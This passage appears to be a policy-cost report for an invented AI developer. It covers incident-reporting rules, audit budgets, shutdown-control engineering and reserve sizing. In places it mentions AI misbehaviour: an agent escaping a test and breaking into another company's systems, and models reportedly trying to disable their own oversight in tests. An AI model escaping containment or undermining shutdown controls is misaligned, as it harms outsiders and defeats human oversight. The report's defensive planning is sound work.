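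Deadlines for reporting incidents run from 24 hours to 15 days, but the definitions of an incident are harder to reconcile. The last column applies each definition to a case much like July's breach, with an agent escaping from a test and breaking into another company's systems without injuring anyone. A dash again marks a question for the developer's lawyers.

| Text | Deadline | Would this case count? |
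|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that the test was not designed to provoke |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | – |
| EU Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, within 5 days |
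| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, if the escape is a "loss of control", which the bill does not define |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Disputed, because of the bill's exclusion for testing |

The New York deadline is the one Kodama and Chen gave in January. The Illinois deadline comes from Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, which describes the bill as it stood before the governor signed it. The lawyers should check both deadlines against the final statutes.

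California's incident reporting rules differ from the federal bill's mainly in requiring injury or death. SB 53 covers loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, only when someone is hurt or killed, while the July FRONTIER text has no such condition for either event. If a thief copied the weights and harmed nobody, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours under the federal bill and within five days under the EU Code, but might not have to report it to California.

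The single record can supply the facts for every form, but someone still has to decide which forms to send. For that, the developer needs a short checklist for each law and a lawyer who can work through them at short notice. It also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Reporting early is usually sensible because the July FRONTIER text would let developers amend a report, and updates are expected under the EU Code anyway. Those updates are an interim report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

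Early reporting can increase a company's legal risk, though, because state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could also sue for penalties under the FRONTIER Act. Wiblin says California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. An early report should separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would give it 72 hours from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Lau and colleagues report that Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI announced five days later that its own agent was responsible. A developer therefore needs logs of all traffic leaving its test environments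 so that it can tell when its model was involved in a breach at another organisation.

A company can meet a 24-hour deadline with an on-call rota of engineers and lawyers who can respond within two or three hours, which leaves most of a day to write the report. This is much cheaper than having one person at work at every hour, which takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff before holidays. The company should rehearse at least once on a weekend, when the rota is most likely to fail.

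### What the programme costs

Cost figures from other industries show how large compliance can become, but they are a poor guide to the price of an AI audit. O'Keefe and Frazier collect several:

- California's 2019 estimate of $55 billion for initial compliance with its consumer privacy law
- an estimate of $61 billion for compliance with financial crime rules in the United States and Canada, published in 2024
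- a "nuclear premium" of 23% on concrete and 41% on steel in nuclear plants, from a 2017 review

The first two figures are totals for whole economies. The nuclear figures are more instructive because they come from quality checks and paperwork on ordinary materials. O'Keefe and Frazier attribute much of the rise in nuclear costs to safety rules that grew and kept changing. An AI developer's costs could rise in the same way if it has to redo its records each time a definition changes.

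Political estimates need even more caution. A tech trade group estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate doesn't show what one company would save on reporting.

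A developer can build a more useful estimate from staff time, computing and quotes from outside firms. The invented developer pays $400,000 a year for each member of staff, including overheads. Its programme for 2027, before any new federal law, looks like this:

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and running tests | 10 staff | $4.0M |
| Computing | 3 rounds at $500,000 | $1.5M |
| Secure test environment | Equipment, monitoring and outside checks | $1.0M |
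| Records, publication and incidents | 5 staff | $2.0M |
| Outside evaluators | 300 days at $5,000 | $1.5M |
| *Total* | | *$10.0M* |

Much of this spending would make sense without any law. For comparison, O'Keefe and Frazier cite research finding that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on all regulatory tasks. If the invented developer had a payroll of $300 million, that share would be about $4 million. Its 15 staff in the table cost $6 million, which seems plausible for a company with unusually dangerous products.

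A new federal reporting and audit law would add about $4 million in its first full year. The table also gives a range, because the central figure looks more precise than it is.

| Extra item | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | $0.7M | $1.5M | $3.0M |
| Staff to support the auditor and fix problems | $0.6M | $1.2M | $2.4M |
| Secure access, new data formats and registration | $0.2M | $0.5M | $1.0M |
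| Staff to assess and report more kinds of incident | $0.4M | $0.8M | $1.2M |
| *Total* | *$1.9M* | *$4.0M* | *$7.6M* |

The low audit fee is based on the framework with 40 promises, and the high one on 120 promises and doubled daily rates for auditors, which could happen if every developer hired auditors at the same time. The developer could narrow this range at little cost by asking two or three firms to quote for auditing its actual framework.

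The $4 million also excludes any savings from sharing costs with another audit. Illinois will require one from 2028 anyway. If one firm did both audits together, and this saved half the federal fee and half the support work, the extra cost would fall to $2.65 million. That saving is plausible because both audits examine internal controls, but the Illinois audit also covers duties that may not appear in the company's framework.

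### Whether AI will make the work cheaper

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will soon do many compliance tasks cheaply and largely by itself. Their examples include running evaluations, compiling transparency reports, watching for incidents and sending disclosures to regulators, which make up a good part of the programme above. Their paper is partly a reply to claims that regulation must hold back innovation. If AI progress lowers the cost of complying, they say, governments can regulate earlier with less risk of stifling the industry.

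The argument for automating compliance is strongest for filling in forms. Once a company has one good record, an AI system can use it to draft reports for five regulators in minutes, and a lawyer can check them. The single record and automated compliance complement each other, because software can't fill in a form with facts that nobody recorded.

The argument that automation will lower compliance costs is weaker for outside checks. Regulators want an auditor because the developer has an interest in the result, and the July FRONTIER text would require the lead auditor to sign and certify the findings. Using a model to test itself or a closely related model is also a problem when one of the risks being tested is that the model deceives its developer. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger remaining costs than the law professor Paul Ohm, who predicts that automation will bring compliance costs close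 to zero.

Better models could also make testing more expensive. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful, and so is understanding why they act as they do. If each new model needs twice as many test rounds, the invented developer's computing bill rises by $1.5 million a year, which could cancel much of the saving on staff.

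Staff account for $2 million of the $4 million estimate. If AI halved their work, the extra cost would fall to $3 million, and if it also halved the number of auditor days, to $2.25 million. Automation could plausibly cut the cost by a quarter to almost a half, but the developer would still need a separate budget line for the remaining cost.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do enough of the compliance work. The July FRONTIER text has fixed deadlines for its audit. If Congress adopted such a trigger, a developer would have to forecast AI progress as well as politics to know when its duties began.

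The possibility of falling prices matters most for long contracts. Suppose an audit firm offers the invented developer a choice between $1.5 million for one year and $1.2 million a year for three years. The long contract costs $3.6 million. If prices stay the same, buying one year at a time costs $4.5 million, so the long contract saves $900,000. If prices halve every year, buying yearly costs about $2.6 million, so the long contract costs almost $1 million more. The two options cost the same if prices fall by about 22% a year.

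A larger risk is that a new rule disqualifies the audit firm. If that happened after the first year, a developer without an exit clause would owe $2.4 million for audits that no regulator would accept. The right to cancel is therefore worth more than the discount. A sensible contract for 2027 would run for one year with an option to renew, reserve the time of named experts, and let the developer cancel if a regulator rejects the firm. If the firm wants a longer commitment, the developer can ask for a yearly price review to share in any savings when the auditors start using AI.

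## Paying for the ability to shut a model down

The AI Kill Switch Act is more useful to engineers than most pending bills because it lists the actions a company must be able to take. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, so the company would carry out any order itself. The company therefore has to budget for people and procedures as well as software.

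### Turning the clauses into parts

The table sets the clauses of the U.S. House of Representatives text beside the parts that a developer would have to build or maintain.

| Clause | What the developer has to pay for |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | A control in the serving system (the software that passes users' requests to the model) that halts every running copy |
| End users' access | A way to cancel all logins, access keys and open sessions |
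| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Account controls, and software that can recognise a pattern across many accounts |
| Shut the model down | A record of where every copy runs, and a way to take each one out of service |
| Report an incident within 15 days | Monitoring, logs and someone to write the report |
| After an order, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system ran) | Secure storage, and a way to suspend routine deletion |
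| After an order, notify operators and users where practicable | An up-to-date contact list and prepared messages |
| After an order, confirm that the company has obeyed it | Time-stamped records that an inspector can check |
| Throttle the model, disable one ability, or move work to a backup or earlier version (steps the regulator must consider requiring) | Adjustable limits, separate switches for separate abilities, and a tested fallback |

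Stopping inference and ending access need separate controls. An agent may keep working through a long task after its user has logged out, so cancelling logins would not stop it.

Suspending a pattern of use is harder than it looks, because the department, and not just the company, could identify the pattern. If officials send a list of 50 accounts, an engineer can suspend them in minutes. If they send a description of suspicious behaviour, someone has to search the logs for matching accounts and decide how many wrongful suspensions to accept.

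The stop control should also be out of the model's reach. The bill would count a model's interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident. The office of Congressman Ted Lieu quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight in controlled tests. A developer can run the control on separate machines, with credentials that no model or agent holds.

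Preserving records may conflict with promises to delete them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that the company keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days, and that this hurts its relations with customers. Under the bill, a company would have up to 60 days after receiving an order to ask a court to review it. If it waited that long, a 30-day deletion schedule would have erased the relevant logs, unless someone had suspended the schedule.

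Confirming that the company has obeyed an order probably depends most on the record of copies. The department would check the company's confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An engineer can easily show that one server has stopped, but needs a complete list of the servers that were running the model to show that the whole model has stopped.

### The shutdown order of June 2026

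The export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows what obeying a shutdown order might involve. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and barred every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately.

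Status notices from that night give a rough timeline. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copies Anthropic's notice, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) copies one from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026) show notices from two software companies that offered Fable 5 in their own products. *Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, gives the time at which calls were failing. All times in the table are in Eastern time, on the assumption that IsDown's were in UTC.

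| Time | Event | Since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | The order arrives | – |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:59 p.m. | By now, software calls to both models return errors that point to Opus 4.8, an older model | 4 h 38 min |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 and that agents set to use it will run on Opus 4.8 | 5 h 43 min |
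| 4:25 a.m. | Netlify reports that its customers' requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min |

Most of these times are when announcements were made, so access may have ended somewhat earlier. The order still arrived at the end of the working week and work continued into the night, which is a good reason to pay for an on-call rota.

AWS offered Fable 5 through its own service, Amazon Bedrock, and through a separate platform that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Anthropic had to ask AWS to shut off access to the model on Bedrock. A useful record of copies therefore has to list, for each place the model runs, who can switch it off and how to reach them at night.

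According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report on the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic told developers that new sessions would open on the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 would end in errors. A tested fallback should save work in progress and redirect new requests. It may not need many extra computers, because the machines that served the suspended model can run an older one if someone has kept it ready to load.

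The fallback may also have to last for weeks. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The June interruption lasted 19 days for most users, and access returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, with the cloud partners to follow as quickly as possible. A developer therefore needs to be able to switch a model back on for one approved group at a time.

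At $1.3 million a day, a 19-day interruption would cost the invented developer up to $25 million in revenue. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Suppose such controls would have let the developer keep serving customers who bring in half its revenue, and that it sees a 10% chance of a similar order by June 2028. The controls would then be worth up to $1.25 million. But they would be intrusive, and business customers would have to check their own employees' nationality. Nothing in the AI Kill Switch Act calls for these controls, so the developer should budget for them separately and justify them by the risk of another export-control order.

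### What the bill leaves open

The bill gives no deadline for stopping a model. After an order, the company must preserve records, notify users and confirm that it has obeyed "as soon as practicable", but that phrase does not directly govern the shutdown. Meeting a five-minute limit would cost much more than meeting a four-hour one. An engineer woken by a phone call can shut a model down within four hours by following written instructions. A five-minute limit requires automatic controls, backups for those controls, and someone awake at all times. Until there is a rule, a sensible target might be one hour for the company's own machines and four hours for its partners'.

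The bill also leaves unclear what counts as shutting a model down. It lists stopping inference and shutting down as separate abilities, so shutting down presumably means something more. It can't mean deleting the model, because the company would have to preserve the weights. OpenAI (2026) reports that after the July breach at Hugging Face, it deactivated a research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. A developer could use those three steps as its working definition.

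The cost depends partly on how the rules treat copies of the model run by cloud partners. A developer must have the "technical capability" to stop its model, and a regulator might not accept a contract that lets the developer ask a partner to stop it. If the regulator insists on direct control, the developer has to negotiate it with each partner and then build it. A large cloud company that sells access to the model might also have to comply itself.

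A developer can't recall weights once it has published them for anyone to download. It could still shut down its own hosted service, but it couldn't stop other people from running their copies. The bill addresses this only indirectly, by requiring the department to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions each year. Anyone proposing to publish a model's weights should therefore have to show how this would affect the shutdown plan.

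The bill's largest gap is internal use, because it excludes structured testing and might not cover an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face breach. Lieu's office attributed the breach to GPT 5.6 Sol and said the bill would address the problems it had caused. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main cause was a research model of comparable size that the company used only internally.

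The bill could also be read to cover some internal models. A company qualifies because of a system it sells, but it would then have to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of the computing used to develop the system. A laboratory with one successful product might therefore need a shutdown control for every model developed with more than $100 million of computing, including those it has never released. The testing exclusion would still limit which incidents it had to report and when the department could issue an emergency order.

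The bill might not have authorised the June order either, although Lieu's office cites that case too. The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct by a model that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The government's concern in June was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic said it knew of no case that had led to a harmful result, so a covered incident might have been hard to establish.

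The hypothetical developer should include its internal and test machines in the stop control, whatever the final definition is. The breach shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, and the June order applied to the company's own staff. If the developer added those machines later, it would have to change and retest a control already in use.

### Costs of emergency stops in other industries

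Gas and oil pipelines have a federal emergency-stop rule with a published cost estimate. *Pipeline Safety* (2022), from the US pipeline safety regulator PHMSA, requires operators to fit remote-control or automatic shut-off valves, or something equally safe, on most large new or entirely replaced pipelines. After identifying a rupture, operators must close the valves "as soon as practicable", the same words as in the AI bill, and within 30 minutes at most. They must also maintain the valves, review every emergency closure, and hold drills if they rely on hand-operated equipment.

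PHMSA estimated the cost at about $5.9 million a year for all operators combined. The cost is probably this low because the rule mostly exempts existing pipelines, and fitting a valve during construction is much easier than digging up a line to add one. An AI developer may save money in the same way by building shutdown controls into the serving system for its next model. However, the total is a poor guide to what one AI company would pay, and PHMSA did not put a dollar value on the benefits.

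One of the accidents behind the rule happened in July 2010, when an Enbridge pipeline spilled about 800,000 gallons of crude oil near Marshall, Michigan, causing about $1 billion in damage. Enbridge already had remote-control valves and closed them as soon as it confirmed the rupture, but confirming it took 18 hours. PHMSA concluded that the delay had made the valves "essentially useless".

Two months later a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. The operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, took 95 minutes to cut off the gas. By the state regulator's account, it confirmed the rupture after 74 minutes and closed the valves 21 minutes after that. If the later 30-minute limit were counted from confirmation, the company would have met it even though the fire burned for more than an hour and a half. PHMSA therefore also defined the warning signs operators must investigate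 and required written procedures for identifying a rupture.

A developer that spends everything on the switch could make Enbridge's mistake, because someone also has to notice that a model is misbehaving and have the authority to stop it without finding an executive first. The invented developer loses about $55,000 in revenue for each hour offline, so ten one-hour false alarms would cost $550,000. If letting the on-call engineer act alone cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, it would save an expected $5 million. False alarms also hurt customers, especially hospitals or utilities that depend on the model, and the bill directs the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. The engineer should therefore be able to throttle the model or cut off one group of users before shutting it down for everyone.

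Financial regulators have costed a related control in staff hours. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), a proposal from the US futures regulator, estimated that an exchange would pay $155,520 once for a tool that stops traders from trading with themselves:

| Staff | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | 480 | $70 | $33,600 |
| Business analyst | 480 | $52 | $24,960 |
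| Tester | 480 | $52 | $24,960 |
| Two developers | 960 combined | $75 | $72,000 |
| *Total* | *2,400* | | *$155,520* |

More than half of the money goes to management, analysis and testing, so a budget that counts only programmers would be much too small. Each employee of the hypothetical developer costs $400,000 a year, or about $222 an hour over 1,800 hours, so the same 2,400 hours would cost it about $530,000. This estimate is a useful check on the price of one software control, but the tool blocks certain trades and is not itself a kill switch.

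The same proposal would have required trading firms to have systems for cancelling their orders, with some freedom in how to design them, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Approves Proposed Rule on Automated Trading*. The CFTC withdrew the proposal four and a half years later, so it never became binding (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020).

The pipeline rule survived in part, but it came more than ten years after Congress ordered it in 2011. PHMSA (2024) records that in May 2023, seven months after the rule took effect, a federal appeals court struck it down for gathering lines, which collect oil and gas from wells. Neither history gives much support to the AI bill's 90-day timetable.

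### Sorting the parts into two stages

The $3 million first stage should include every part the developer would need to obey any order to stop its model, whoever issued the order. These parts would help under the AI Kill Switch Act, under an emergency order from the Commerce Department or a judge, and in another case like June's. The costs below are invented and include the first year of on-call work and drills.

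| First-stage part | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control for all the company's own machines, including test machines | 2 staff-years | $0.8M |
| Account, key and session controls | 1.5 staff-years | $0.6M |
| Fallback to an earlier version | 1 staff-year and some computing | $0.5M |
| People on call | Extra pay and training | $0.4M |
| Record of where copies run, with contacts | Half a staff-year | $0.2M |
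| Preserving weights and logs | Storage and some staff time | $0.2M |
| Drills | Four a year, with 20 people for a day | $0.2M |
| Time-stamped record of every shutdown step | A quarter of a staff-year | $0.1M |
| *Total* | | *$3.0M* |

About $1 million of this would recur every year, mainly for the rota, the drills and the upkeep of the fallback. The estimate assumes the developer can extend the monitoring and incident logs it already pays for under its reporting programme. If it has neither, the first stage will cost more.

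The remaining $10 million depends on choices that the regulator has not made.

| Second-stage part | Open question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling and separate switches for individual abilities | Will the rule require graduated steps, and which ones? | $2.5M |
| Detecting patterns of use, and concealment by the model | How must a developer recognise them? | $2.0M |
| Direct control over cloud partners' copies | Is a contractual right enough? | $1.5M |
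| Automatic and duplicate controls, with night staff | How fast must the model stop? | $1.5M |
| Full-scale backup for customers' work | Must all dependent work continue? | $1.5M |
| Proof in the regulator's format, and outside tests | What evidence will an inspector accept? | $1.0M |
| *Total* | | *$10.0M* |

Some of these parts reduce harm even if no rule comes. Disabling one dangerous ability is often better than shutting down the whole model, and it disrupts fewer customers. If one ability causes most of a developer's concern, the developer might reasonably build a basic version of this control in the first stage. For example, it might block a category of hacking requests for everyone. It should wait for the rule before building a separate switch for every ability, because a regulator may divide abilities differently.

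Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that any of this would work in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) he says it is "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately to deal with cyber intrusions. The pipeline accidents partly support him, because recognising the problem was the slowest step. The department would also have to identify an incident and consult two other agencies before issuing an order. But a developer can use its own controls without waiting for an order, so his objection is weaker against the stop control than against features that only produce evidence for an inspector.

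Supporters of the bill expect commercial benefits too. Lieu's office quotes Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, as saying that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers. He gives no figures, so the invented budget includes no extra sales.

### Preparing for the 90-day deadline

The bill would have the department issue its binding rule 90 days after enactment, but it does not say how long companies would then have to comply. If $8 million of the second stage is staff time, or 20 staff-years, finishing it in 90 days would take about 80 people, compared with 20 over a full year. Few mid-sized developers could move 80 engineers to one project, and new staff would need time to learn the serving system.

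A developer can shorten the second stage without building it early. During the first stage, engineers can write down two or three possible designs for each open question, get a cloud partner's price for direct control, and find out which abilities they could switch off separately. They can also design the stop control so that they can add features later. If a bill passes, the team can start on the parts named in the statute without waiting for the rule, and postpone the inspector's format until the department publishes one.

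The voluntary standards could still cause rework. A developer that finished on day 90 might learn on day 180 that the department recommends a different test for whether a model has stopped. The standards would not bind the developer, but an inspector might use them anyway. The department must also rewrite the shutdown rule every year, so a recommendation could become a requirement. It makes sense to keep the test procedure separate from the controls, so staff can change one without rebuilding the other.

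Regular drills are more valuable because developers have 30 days to fix minor violations and technical defects without penalty. If a drill shows that servers in one region keep answering requests for 20 minutes after the stop command, the 30 days start from that discovery. Engineers must be available to make the fix, so the company should not schedule a drill just before a product launch or a holiday.

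As worded, the cure would also apply to emergency orders. A developer whose stop control failed during an incident for a technical reason might escape the $20 million daily fine by repairing the control within 30 days. A regulator would probably dispute that reading after a serious accident, especially if the company had never tested the control. The cure would not help a developer that had never built a required ability, because that is hardly a minor defect and 30 days would be too short to build most of the second stage.

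Credit for good-faith effort is less certain, because it affects only the size of a fine and the bill does not say by how much. The natural evidence of effort would be dated drill results, a list of known faults, and written reasons for choosing one design over another. These records cost almost nothing to keep during the work, and an inspector would have reason to distrust records written after an accident.

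## Setting the year's budget and the reserve

A developer that has costed its testing and shutdown work still has to decide how much money to approve in December 2026. It can commit some of the money now, release some when a named event happens, and keep the rest in reserve in case a law passes. The invented developer's budget for 2027 might look like this:

| Part | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
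| Committed now | Testing and reporting programme | $10.0M |
| Committed now | First stage of the shutdown system | $3.0M |
| Released by triggers | Preparation while a federal bill advances | $3.0M |
| Reserve | The rest of the cost of complying if a bill becomes law | $11.0M |
| *Total* | | *$27.0M* |

The developer would want the committed work whatever Congress does. State law already requires much of the reporting programme, and the first stage would help the company obey a shutdown order from any authority. The other $14 million depends on new federal law.

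The four scenarios run to June 2028, so the developer must be able to carry unspent money into the following year. If its finance department cancels unused balances every December, managers will have a reason to spend the reserve before then, whether or not a law has passed.

A board will probably ask whether $27 million is a sensible total. It could compare the figure with what other laboratories spend, or with the loss the spending is meant to prevent.

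### What other laboratories disclose

Anthropic has published the most specific figure. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. For research done by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when computing helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

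The invented developer spends an average of $833 million a year on AI development. A safety budget of 6% of that would be $50 million, and 12% would be $100 million, although both percentages describe the same company in the same week. Neither percentage is a share of spending. As Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains, some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing, so a share of computing can leave out much of its cost.

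Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, gave no figure for safety research spending and called the returns on safety investment unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft also said that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers. After reading the public version, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

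The missing number is hard to estimate from the available figures. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Six percent of $7.33 billion is about $440 million, but the $7.33 billion presumably includes the computing that serves customers, and the 6% comes from one week of research in the following year. The $440 million also leaves out salaries.

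Staff counts have different problems. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. It identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave no alternative figures. Anthropic objected that safety work is spread across its teams, which is a fair criticism of any count based on job titles. At 3.4% of its spending, the invented developer's safety budget would be $28 million.

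Published ratings don't help a company set its safety budget either. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine companies letter grades based on 37 indicators, none of which measures safety spending or staff numbers. The indicators cover what companies do, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders review the results, which is arguably more useful to the public.

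In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a method that may produce better figures. Each company would log every computing job with its user, model, data and processor hours, then classify it as capability work or something else. They argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error would be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported. The method would then be much better at showing a large shift away from capability research than at comparing two laboratories' safety budgets.

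For now, a developer can track its own safety spending over time as a percentage of research spending, provided it keeps the same definition of safety work, but it should not use a percentage to set the safety budget. A fixed percentage would double the budget whenever research spending doubled, even if the number of models to test stayed the same. It would also reward managers for relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work.

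The developer must also decide whether to take computing for safety research from capability research or from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing among all three. Taking computing from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also postpones the benefits to customers. Among rules that give safety a constant share, Gan found that choosing the share before knowing how well safety research would work was only slightly worse than choosing it with that knowledge, unless the safety work also advanced capability.

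That result somewhat supports committing money early, but the model minimises the risk of catastrophe within a limit on customers' losses, and a company's board has other aims. In the model's baseline case, early safety work that leaves customers worse off cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Those figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured well.

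### What the expected loss would justify

The other way to check the total is to start from the possible loss. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modeled how much a company should pay to protect a set of information. Their model uses the size of the possible loss, its probability without further spending, and a function for how that probability falls as spending rises. It assumes that each extra dollar lowers the probability less than the one before, that no amount of spending removes a risk completely, and that the company cares only about average results. For two broad families of such functions, they found that the company should never spend more than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%.

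A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose the expected loss is *B*, and spending *z* reduces it to *B*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well the spending works. The company wants the lowest total of spending and remaining loss:

*z* + *B*e^(−*kz*)

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss, which gives *z* = ln(*kB*)/*k*. This spending is a share ln(*x*)/*x* of the expected loss, where *x* = *kB* is the expected loss prevented by the first dollar. The share is highest, at 1/*e*, when *x* = *e* (about 2.72).

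The formula also shows why a company should not treat the ceiling as a target. If the first dollar prevents $10 of expected loss, the company should stop at 23%, because little risk remains by then. If the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the company should spend nothing.

Suppose the invented developer has a 2% yearly chance of an accident that would cost it $500 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so the ceiling is about $3.7 million. That is above the $3 million first stage of the shutdown system and well below the $12 million full system.

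Passing this check is not enough to justify the first stage. By the earlier estimate, it prevents only $2 million of expected harm, which is too little to make it worth buying under the model alone. It is worth buying because it also makes a future shutdown duty cheaper to meet. The ceiling applies to everything the developer spends against the same accident, so the part of its testing programme that makes the accident less likely should count towards it.

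The full system looks better over a longer period. If it would protect the developer for four years, the expected loss over that time would be $40 million and the ceiling would be $14.7 million, which is more than the system's price before upkeep.

The 37% figure is less certain than it looks. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives an example in which the best level of spending reaches up to 50% of the value at risk, and shows that slightly looser assumptions allow more. At 50%, the invented developer's ceiling would be $5 million. The estimate of the accident's probability matters at least as much, since a 4% chance would double the original ceiling to $7.4 million and a 1% chance would halve it. Nobody has enough experience of frontier AI accidents to say which estimate is right.

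Above all, the model leaves out harm to other people. It minimises only the company's own losses, but a frontier AI model can do most of its damage to outsiders who are never compensated. The $12 million system would fit under the ceiling if the expected loss were $32.6 million a year. At a 2% chance, that implies a total loss of about $1.63 billion, with $500 million falling on the developer and about $1.13 billion on outsiders. An accident that disrupted hospitals or power supplies could plausibly do that much damage. The budget should therefore show two ceilings, one based on the company's own loss and one based on everybody's.

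The model also treats a 2% chance of losing $500 million the same as a certain loss of $10 million. A company with $600 million in revenue might not survive a $500 million loss, so it has reason to spend more than the model's figure.

The Gordon-Loeb model is more useful for dividing money between risks. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a review of the model, gives steps for setting a total budget and dividing it among sets of information. A developer could do the same for possible incidents, such as a theft of model weights or an escape from a test environment. Gordon and Loeb found that the most vulnerable set should not always get the most money, because protecting it may cost too much. A developer that cannot make one risky ability safe at a reasonable price might do better to withhold it from customers and spend the money on another risk.

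The two methods give totals from $3.7 million to $100 million, so neither should replace a budget built from actual duties and quotes. The expected-loss method at least shows which items the developer could not justify by its own expected losses and would have to justify by a legal duty or harm to outsiders.

### Sizing the money held back

The $14 million in the trigger and reserve lines comes from the four scenarios for federal law. The table gives an invented figure for what each scenario would cost beyond the $13 million the developer has already committed.

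| Scenario by June 2028 | Probability | Extra cost | Chance that the cost is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new federal law | 35% | $0 | 35% |
| Reporting and audits | 15% | $4M | 50% |
| Reporting, audits and shutdown | 35% | $14M | 85% |
| Reporting, audits, shutdown and approval before release | 15% | $30M | 100% |

The $14 million consists of $4 million for reporting and audits plus $10 million for the second stage of the shutdown system. The last scenario adds $16 million for preparing applications, paying assessors, and keeping staff and computers available while a finished model waits for approval.

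Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives an expected cost of $10 million: $0.6 million from the second row, $4.9 million from the third and $4.5 million from the last. A company with many separate risks of this size could reasonably set aside the average for each, because money left over from the cheaper outcomes would cover the more expensive ones. The invented developer faces only one Congress, so instead of the $10 million average it will need nothing, $4 million, $14 million or $30 million.

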